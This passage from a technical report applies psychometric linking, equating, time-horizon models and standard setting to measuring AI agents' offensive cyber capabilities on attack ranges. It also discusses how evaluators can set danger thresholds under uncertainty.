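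Prediction also links scores across scenarios, but it fails the symmetry condition. If results on two scenarios have a correlation of 0.6, the best prediction for a model two standard deviations above average on the first is 1.2 standard deviations above average on the second. Predicting back from 1.2 gives 0.72, not 2. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use a prediction formula to convert scores between scenarios, although this asymmetry is not a flaw in the prediction itself.

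When the correlation is high, the two kinds of link nearly agree. Moses reports a rule that researchers in testing should publish a concordance only if the tests correlate at 0.866 or more, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Ten models are too few to establish this, because a correlation of exactly 0.866 in their results would have a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.97.

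### Shared models and shared milestones

To compare two scenarios, evaluators need an anchor, meaning a model or milestone that both scenarios share. (An outside scale, such as the time a human expert needs, is another possibility.)

The simplest design is to run the same models on both scenarios, so that any difference in their results comes from the scenarios or from chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower looks 1.25 logits harder for this model, but the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.1, so these runs are too few to show which scenario is harder. Eight models with similar results would reduce the standard error from 0.94 to about 0.33, if the gap between the scenarios is the same for all of them.

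This design has a serious drawback in school testing, because pupils get tired and may learn something from the first test that helps with the second. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and it remembers nothing from earlier runs unless the evaluators let it keep notes. School examiners often avoid the problem by giving each test to a different random group of pupils, but this method works badly for AI evaluations with few models. If ten models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit are split at random into two groups of five, the groups' average abilities will typically differ by about 0.6 logits.

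The second design uses shared milestones as anchors. Suppose the older models ran only scenario A and the newer ones only scenario B, but both scenarios contain the same password and database steps. If those steps appear 1 logit easier in B, the analyst concludes that the newer models are 1 logit more able and adjusts the rest of B's difficulties to match. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* states the underlying assumption that anchors keep their difficulty from one occasion to the next.

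Moses gives a long-standing rule that anchors should number at least 20 or make up at least 20% of the test. They should also resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. For a 32-step chain, 20% means seven milestones, and taking all seven from the easy opening steps would be a mistake.

Using both designs together takes more work, but it lets evaluators compare two estimates of the shift between scenarios, one from the shared models and one from the shared milestones. A large disagreement between them suggests that something other than ability has changed.

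Although AI agents are easy to retest, some problems are worse than in schools:

- Developers withdraw models, sometimes within a year or two, so a model that ran the old scenario may not be available for the new one. Evaluators can keep an open-weight model indefinitely. But open-weight models usually trail the best ones, so a link that depends on them is least reliable for the models that matter most.
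- Solutions to an old scenario can leak into the training data of new models. Those models then find the old milestones easier than their ability would suggest. If the old milestones are the anchors, the analysis overstates the new models' ability and makes the new scenario look harder than it is. Keeping some anchor milestones unpublished reduces this risk.
- Budgets and software change. An old result with 10 million tokens and a new one with 100 million don't measure the same model under the same conditions, even if the name and version match.

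Errors also build up when evaluators link each new scenario only to the one before it. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 logits, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.6. Between 1994 and 2016, the SAT's designers linked each new version to four older ones, which also made a single faulty link easier to notice. Evaluators could do something similar by keeping two or three old ranges working.

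### Calculating the link

*IRT Equating using mirt* describes two ways to put tests on one scale using shared items. The analyst can fit each test separately and then calculate how to convert one scale to the other, or fit the first test and keep its estimates for the shared items fixed when fitting the second. Separate fits are more useful for a new scenario because they show whether the shared items' estimates agree across the two tests.

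If the two-parameter model holds on both tests, the scales differ only by a slope A and a shift B. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* gives the conversions:

ability on scale 2 = A × ability on scale 1 + B

difficulty on scale 2 = A × difficulty on scale 1 + B

discrimination on scale 2 = discrimination on scale 1 ÷ A

These changes cancel out in a(θ − b), so the predicted chance of success stays the same.

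The mean-sigma method calculates A and B from the anchors' difficulties. A is their standard deviation on scale 2 divided by their standard deviation on scale 1. B is their mean on scale 2 minus A times their mean on scale 1. Suppose two scenarios share three milestones:

| Anchor | Difficulty on scale 1 | Difficulty on scale 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
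| Third | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.98 | |

The slope is 0.98/0.82 = 1.2 and the shift is 0.8 − 1.2 × 0 = 0.8. A model with an ability of 0.5 on scale 1 therefore has an ability of 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4 on scale 2.

The same method works with shared models. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* applies it to people who took both tests, using their abilities instead of item difficulties.

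The Rasch model fixes the slope at 1, so only the shift has to be estimated. The anchors are 0.8 higher on average, which puts the evaluated model at 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The two methods differ by only 0.1 here, but the gap widens away from the anchors. For a model with an ability of 3, the mean-sigma method gives 4.4 and the Rasch shift gives 3.8. No anchor is harder than 1 on scale 1, so both values are extrapolations.

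With so few anchors, the simpler method is usually safer. If ten attempts at each anchor in each scenario give difficulty estimates with standard errors of 0.63 logits, the shift estimated from three anchors has a standard error of about 0.5 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.8. The slope is even less reliable, because the errors in the difficulty estimates are more than half as large as the spread of difficulty across the anchors.

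One badly estimated anchor can also distort the mean-sigma result. Suppose the scenarios share a fourth milestone that models almost never pass, with a difficulty of 5 on scale 1. The original conversion puts it at 6.8 on scale 2, but the analyst estimates 9. The slope rises to 1.6, and a model with an ability of 2 on scale 1 moves to 4.05 instead of 3.2. But the change from 6.8 to 9 hardly affects the observed results, because a model with an ability of 2 on scale 2 has less than a 2% chance of passing the milestone at either difficulty.

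Characteristic-curve methods avoid this problem by comparing predicted success rates instead of difficulties. The analyst draws each anchor's curve from both fits, then chooses the A and B that bring the curves closest together. Haebara's method adds up the squared gaps between each anchor's two curves, while Stocking and Lord's compares the expected total score on all the anchors. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* reports simulations in which Haebara's method worked best when gaps near the middle of the ability range were weighted most heavily, since estimates are most precise there.

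Equipercentile linking matches a score in one scenario to the score with the same percentile rank in another, using the same group of models for both. If 80% of the models average 12 steps or fewer in scenario A, and 80% average 7 or fewer in scenario B, then 12 in A corresponds to 7 in B. The method doesn't need an ability model. It also doesn't assume that steps are locally independent, so it suits counts from gated chains. But with ten models, each one makes up a tenth of the ranking, so the result is coarse.

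A linear version matches only the mean and standard deviation. If the models average 10 steps in A with a standard deviation of 4, and 6 steps in B with a standard deviation of 2, then 12 steps in A correspond to 6 + (12 − 10) × 2/4 = 7 steps in B. Either calculation produces a conversion table even if the scenarios have nothing in common. Moses points out that analysts could align two sets of random numbers in the same way, and the result would predict nothing.

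### When an anchor changes difficulty

Moses recommends placing shared questions in similar positions on both tests, because a question's context can affect its difficulty. There is evidence of this for language models too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate social media comments with a ten-question survey, then repeated the survey with the questions in reverse order. Four models became significantly less willing to choose the more hateful answers. The odds changed by a factor of 1.31 for one model and 1.84 for another (0.27 and 0.61 logits). No question in that survey depended on passing an earlier one.

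In an attack chain, the steps before an anchor can change its difficulty more directly. They determine which passwords the agent has found, how much of the network it knows, and how many tokens it has left. Even if the machine and flaw are the same, an agent that arrives with a full map of the network may find the milestone much easier.

Earlier steps also determine which runs reach the anchor. In the example of good and bad plans above, the success rate rose from 50% at the first step to 76% at the third, although the steps were equally hard. A milestone that came first in one scenario and third in another would therefore look 1.2 logits easier in the second. If it were the only anchor, the analyst would credit every model in the second scenario with 1.2 logits of ability it didn't have.

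An analyst can start looking for a changed anchor by comparing the anchors with one another. Suppose the worked example had a fourth anchor that shifted by 2.6 logits, while the other three shifted by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average shift would rise from 0.8 to 1.25, and the odd anchor would be easy to spot. *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004* kept only shared questions whose difficulty had changed by less than 1, which left 30 questions.

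A cut-off of 1 logit would be too strict for most cyber ranges. With ten attempts at each anchor in each scenario, about a quarter of sound anchors would exceed it by chance, compared with almost none at 100 attempts.

The comparison also can't detect a change that affects all the anchors equally. If the new scenario allows more tokens and this makes every anchor 0.5 logits easier, the anchors still agree perfectly, and the models appear more able instead. Running an old model in the new scenario exposes the error, because that model would do better than before on the same milestones.

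Evaluators can then use prepared starts to separate the possible causes. They start the same models at the anchor in both scenarios, with the same information and budget. If the success rates match there but differ in full runs, the earlier steps cause the difference. The evaluators can then still use the milestone as an anchor, but only with results from the prepared starts. If the success rates differ even from the prepared starts, something about the milestone or its surroundings differs between the scenarios.

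### Linking AI benchmarks

No published link between attack ranges has used all these checks, but researchers have linked many other AI tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using only existing results. The dataset had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so the link depends on models tested on several of the same benchmarks. To ensure enough overlap, the study left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

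Their formula looks like the two-parameter model, but it predicts a model's average score on a benchmark instead of its success on one question. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues call WinoGrande an anchor, but it only sets the scale's zero and unit. The benchmarks are linked by models tested on more than one of them, so checking that the results barely changed with a different anchor was not very informative. A stronger test was to drop random sets of benchmarks and repeat the analysis 100 times. The estimated yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the repetitions.

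However, the link differs between developers' models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A conversion between the two benchmarks would therefore depend on whose models the analyst used, violating population invariance. Many of the scores also came from outside sources with different test set-ups.

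Two other limitations would apply to attack ranges. Splitting a benchmark into two similar parts doubles its influence on the scale, much as splitting a milestone does. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, because few models have done well on them. A new range that no model has come close to finishing would have the same problem.

The formula assumes that scores rise smoothly with ability, so evaluators who applied it to attack ranges would also have to choose the score carefully. If the thirteenth step of a 20-step gated chain is very hard, models with a wide range of abilities will all average about 12 steps, and the smooth curve will fit badly. Fitting a sequential model to the individual steps would be better where the data exist.

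In their main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol used a single shared item to align two scales. They fitted one scale to the nine language models' ratings of hateful comments and another to those of human raters, then shifted the human scale until the question about a comment's sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The questions about respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on the two scales. Those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale, and two questions changed rank.

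Changing the anchor shifts every question by the same amount, so it affects claims about whether a particular question is harder for language models, but not the finding about spacing. If language models and people treat the sentiment question differently, every other comparison will be wrong too. In the worked example with three milestones, using only the first anchor would place the model at 1.1, and using only the third would place it at 1.5.

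A question's difficulty can change even when it is translated exactly. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 language models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on general knowledge questions in seven. They fitted a separate scale for each language and compared how the questions ranked across languages. On the mathematics problems, agreement about difficulty was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement about discrimination was only 0.19, which is another reason to be wary of links that rely on discrimination.

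They then used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable as anchors to adjust for some languages being harder overall. Even after this adjustment, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average change was 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for general knowledge.

Model rankings were more stable across languages than the difficulty of individual questions. Dhar and colleagues used a Rasch model fitted in one language to choose half the mathematics problems. The models' ranking on those problems had a median correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the full test in another language, and the equivalent figure for general knowledge was 0.88. Changes in the difficulty of individual questions partly cancel out over a large set, but less so in an attack chain, which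 has far fewer items. If the difficulty of anchor milestones varied between scenarios as much as that of the mathematics problems did between languages, a link based on seven milestones would have a standard error of about 0.5 logits, even with unlimited runs.

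## Tying the scale to human working time and danger thresholds

A common scale lets evaluators compare models across scenarios, but nobody can judge from an ability of 2 logits whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators can give the number a meaning by relating difficulty to the time a human expert needs, or by asking experts to mark the point on the scale where a risk decision should change.

### The time horizon as an item response model

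METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time an expert takes. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the horizon is h = 2^(α/β). Putting h back into the formula gives

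ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the two-parameter model with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty, except that the slope β varies by agent instead of by task. The difficulty comes from measured human working time rather than from the models' successes and failures.

For example, if t is in minutes, α = 4 and β = 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes. Each doubling of expert time lowers the log-odds by 0.8. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.8 = 1.73 doublings shorter than 32 minutes, which puts the 80% horizon at 9.6 minutes.

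Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so they aren't separate measurements. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on its hardest tasks. The improvement flattens the whole curve, even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

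### How closely difficulty follows human time

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating difficulty from AI results alone. It fitted a two-parameter model to several benchmarks together, then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's 170 tasks with the logarithms of their human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

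The fit is close, but individual tasks still vary widely around it. Suppose the tasks' times have a standard deviation of four doublings. The unexplained 19% of the variance then has a standard deviation of 1.7 doublings, so a typical task could take about 3.3 times as long as predicted from its difficulty, or a third as long. The fit is close partly because the tasks range so widely, from single computer actions to research projects.

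Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures.

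The flat stretch matters for attack chains because individual steps are often short. The 32 steps of The Last Ones average 37.5 minutes each, so many probably take an expert less than half an hour. If the same pattern holds for hacking, expert time will be a poor guide to which of those short steps are harder. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the line extends to tasks longer than the current ones.

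### Cyber time horizons

Three groups have applied the method to hacking tasks.

| Study | Chance of success | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |

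Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five existing benchmarks, with estimated expert completion times ranging from half a second to 25 hours. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), acknowledges that each model got only one attempt per task. The Lyptus study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten professional security experts. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

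The studies agree much more closely on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are. At a five-month doubling time, Peters' 6 minutes in July 2025 would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus estimated that model's horizon at about three hours, roughly 11 times as long. The two studies differ in their tasks, expert times, number of attempts and token budgets. In the Lyptus study, a larger token budget raised one horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at that study's doubling time.

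METR's software horizons show the same contrast. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a serious problem for a danger threshold, which depends on the level of the horizon. At AISI's doubling time, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when models cross a threshold by nearly six months.

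The tests also have few hard tasks left. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit, so the results can't show where its reliability starts to fall. METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

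### Why hours don't add up along a chain

AISI doesn't use its cyber ranges to estimate horizons, because at the time of the study it had only two. Even with more ranges, an evaluator couldn't just add up the hours of the steps. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and faces three chains that each take an expert four hours in total. If the steps are independent, the horizon formula gives these chances of completing the whole chain:

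| How the four hours are divided | Chance if β = 1 | Chance if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One four-hour step | 50% | 50% |
| Four one-hour steps | 60% | 29% |
| Sixteen 15-minute steps | 75% | 13% |

Dividing the same total hours of work into shorter steps makes the chain easier if the curve is steep, because the agent almost never fails a short step, but harder if the curve is flatter, because small risks of failure accumulate.

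METR's definition of a task avoids part of this problem. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It reserves long durations for work that people can't easily split, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Attack chains fall between these two cases, since later steps use what earlier ones uncovered, but many steps could also be separate tasks.

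Human time can also include hours in which nothing difficult happens, such as when an expert waits for a scan to finish or types a long set of routine commands. In an extreme case from *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, people took an average of 41.6 hours on one challenge, yet 82% of them solved it, and successful AI models needed between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Another challenge averaged 2,440 hours, more than 100 days around the clock, so these figures probably include long periods when nobody was working. METR's method is better in this respect because METR pays people to finish as quickly as they can.

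Nobody has published how the 20 expert hours for The Last Ones divide among its 32 steps, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps can't be converted into working time either. Crediting the model with 17/32 of the total, or 10.6 hours, would assume that every step takes equally long.

It is safer to treat the whole chain as one 20-hour item. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs, which would put its horizon at about 28 hours if β were 0.8. The older version completed it in 3 of 10, which would put its horizon at just under 10 hours. A single chain is weak evidence about 20-hour attacks in general, and ten runs leave each estimate very uncertain, but this calculation doesn't depend on how the designers divided the chain into steps.

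### Asking experts where the danger begins

Even a perfectly measured horizon does not determine how many hours are too many. Examination boards face a similar question when they set a pass mark, a process called standard setting. In a common version, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, judges imagine a borderline candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark.

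For a risk decision, the borderline candidate would be an agent only just capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Suppose judges estimate this agent's chance of success at each milestone in the invented clinic, with a prepared start at each one. They give it a 50% chance at Entry, 70% at Records, 20% at Control and 90% at Shutdown. The threshold is the sum of these probabilities, 2.3 milestones.

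This threshold would misclassify some agents. An agent that reaches Entry, Records and Shutdown scores 3 and meets the threshold even though it can't take over the network, while one that reaches only Entry and Control scores 2 and counts as safe. If the judges' concern is that an agent could take over the network, they should base the threshold on Control instead of the total score.

The Bookmark method, another standard-setting procedure, is closer to this. Judges go through the items from easiest to hardest and mark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below a chosen level, usually two in three. A candidate with a two-in-three chance of success on an item has an ability ln(2) ≈ 0.69 logits above the item's difficulty.

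A two-in-three chance of success is a sensible standard for an examination but far too high for an attack that someone can repeat. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts needs only a 3.4% chance per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. That corresponds to an ability 3.3 logits below the milestone's difficulty, so the examination rule would set the threshold 4 logits too high. Judges therefore need to agree on how many attempts an attacker could make, and on whether a failed attempt would alert the defenders, before they place the mark.

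### Thresholds in company and government practice

Company safety frameworks describe their cyber thresholds in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" if it removed bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a threshold for models that could help with high-impact attacks and cut the cost or resources they required at least tenfold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

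None of these definitions contains a milestone count, and a count would be a poor test of whether a model meets them. OpenAI's definition contains an "or", so a model could qualify through one very hard milestone without completing any chain. Google DeepMind's concerns how much a model saves an attacker, and a model can save an expert many hours without finishing anything by itself. A time horizon doesn't measure those savings either.

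OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" even though the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of longer operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that result along with strong results on individual tasks. Irregular describes the rating as a cautious approach to deployment that early warning signs can trigger. Waiting for end-to-end success would have delayed the warning.

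Official evaluators publish more numbers but don't say where the danger threshold lies. AISI reports average steps on its ranges and groups its shorter tasks by the skill a person would need, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It states that its results don't show when AI will reach any capability threshold, or how well the models would do against defended systems. Constantin reports that when two models solved Zero Energy, a hardened network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The complete attack prompted this advice, which didn't need a step count to justify it.

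### When the interval straddles the threshold

Suppose the clinic's evaluators decide that an agent is dangerous if it gains control in at least 20% of attempts. Control has a difficulty of 2.4, so the threshold is an ability of 2.4 − 1.39 = 1.0 logits. A new model has an estimated ability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6. Its success rate on Control is probably about 14% but could be anywhere from 6% to 31%.

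If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 21%. Whether that justifies stronger safeguards depends on the cost of each possible mistake. A false alarm delays a useful product and may keep it from people who defend networks. A miss puts a dangerous model in the hands of attackers. The evaluators should act if

chance of danger × cost of a miss > chance of safety × cost of a false alarm

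Here that means adding the safeguards if a miss is more than 0.79/0.21 ≈ 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who considers a miss ten times as bad should add them, even though the best estimate is below the threshold.

The common statistical habit of raising an alarm only when the whole 95% interval is above the threshold would lead to the opposite decision, because evaluators would need 97.5% confidence that the model is dangerous. That makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. If they instead raise the alarm unless the whole interval is below the threshold, they are treating a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators should choose the ratio openly before they see the result, because a developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to choose a convenient one afterwards.

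More testing can also change the decision. If further runs halved the standard error and left the estimate at 0.6, the chance of danger would fall to about 5%, and acting would make sense only if a miss were more than 17 times as bad. But the calculation treats the threshold as exact. If the judges disagree about where it belongs, more runs won't reduce that uncertainty.

For the strongest models, extra runs of the same tasks may not narrow the uncertainty much. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 20-hour threshold, the length of The Last Ones, would fall well inside that interval. Cotra attributes the width to the model having nearly exhausted the benchmark, so narrowing the interval would require longer, harder tasks.
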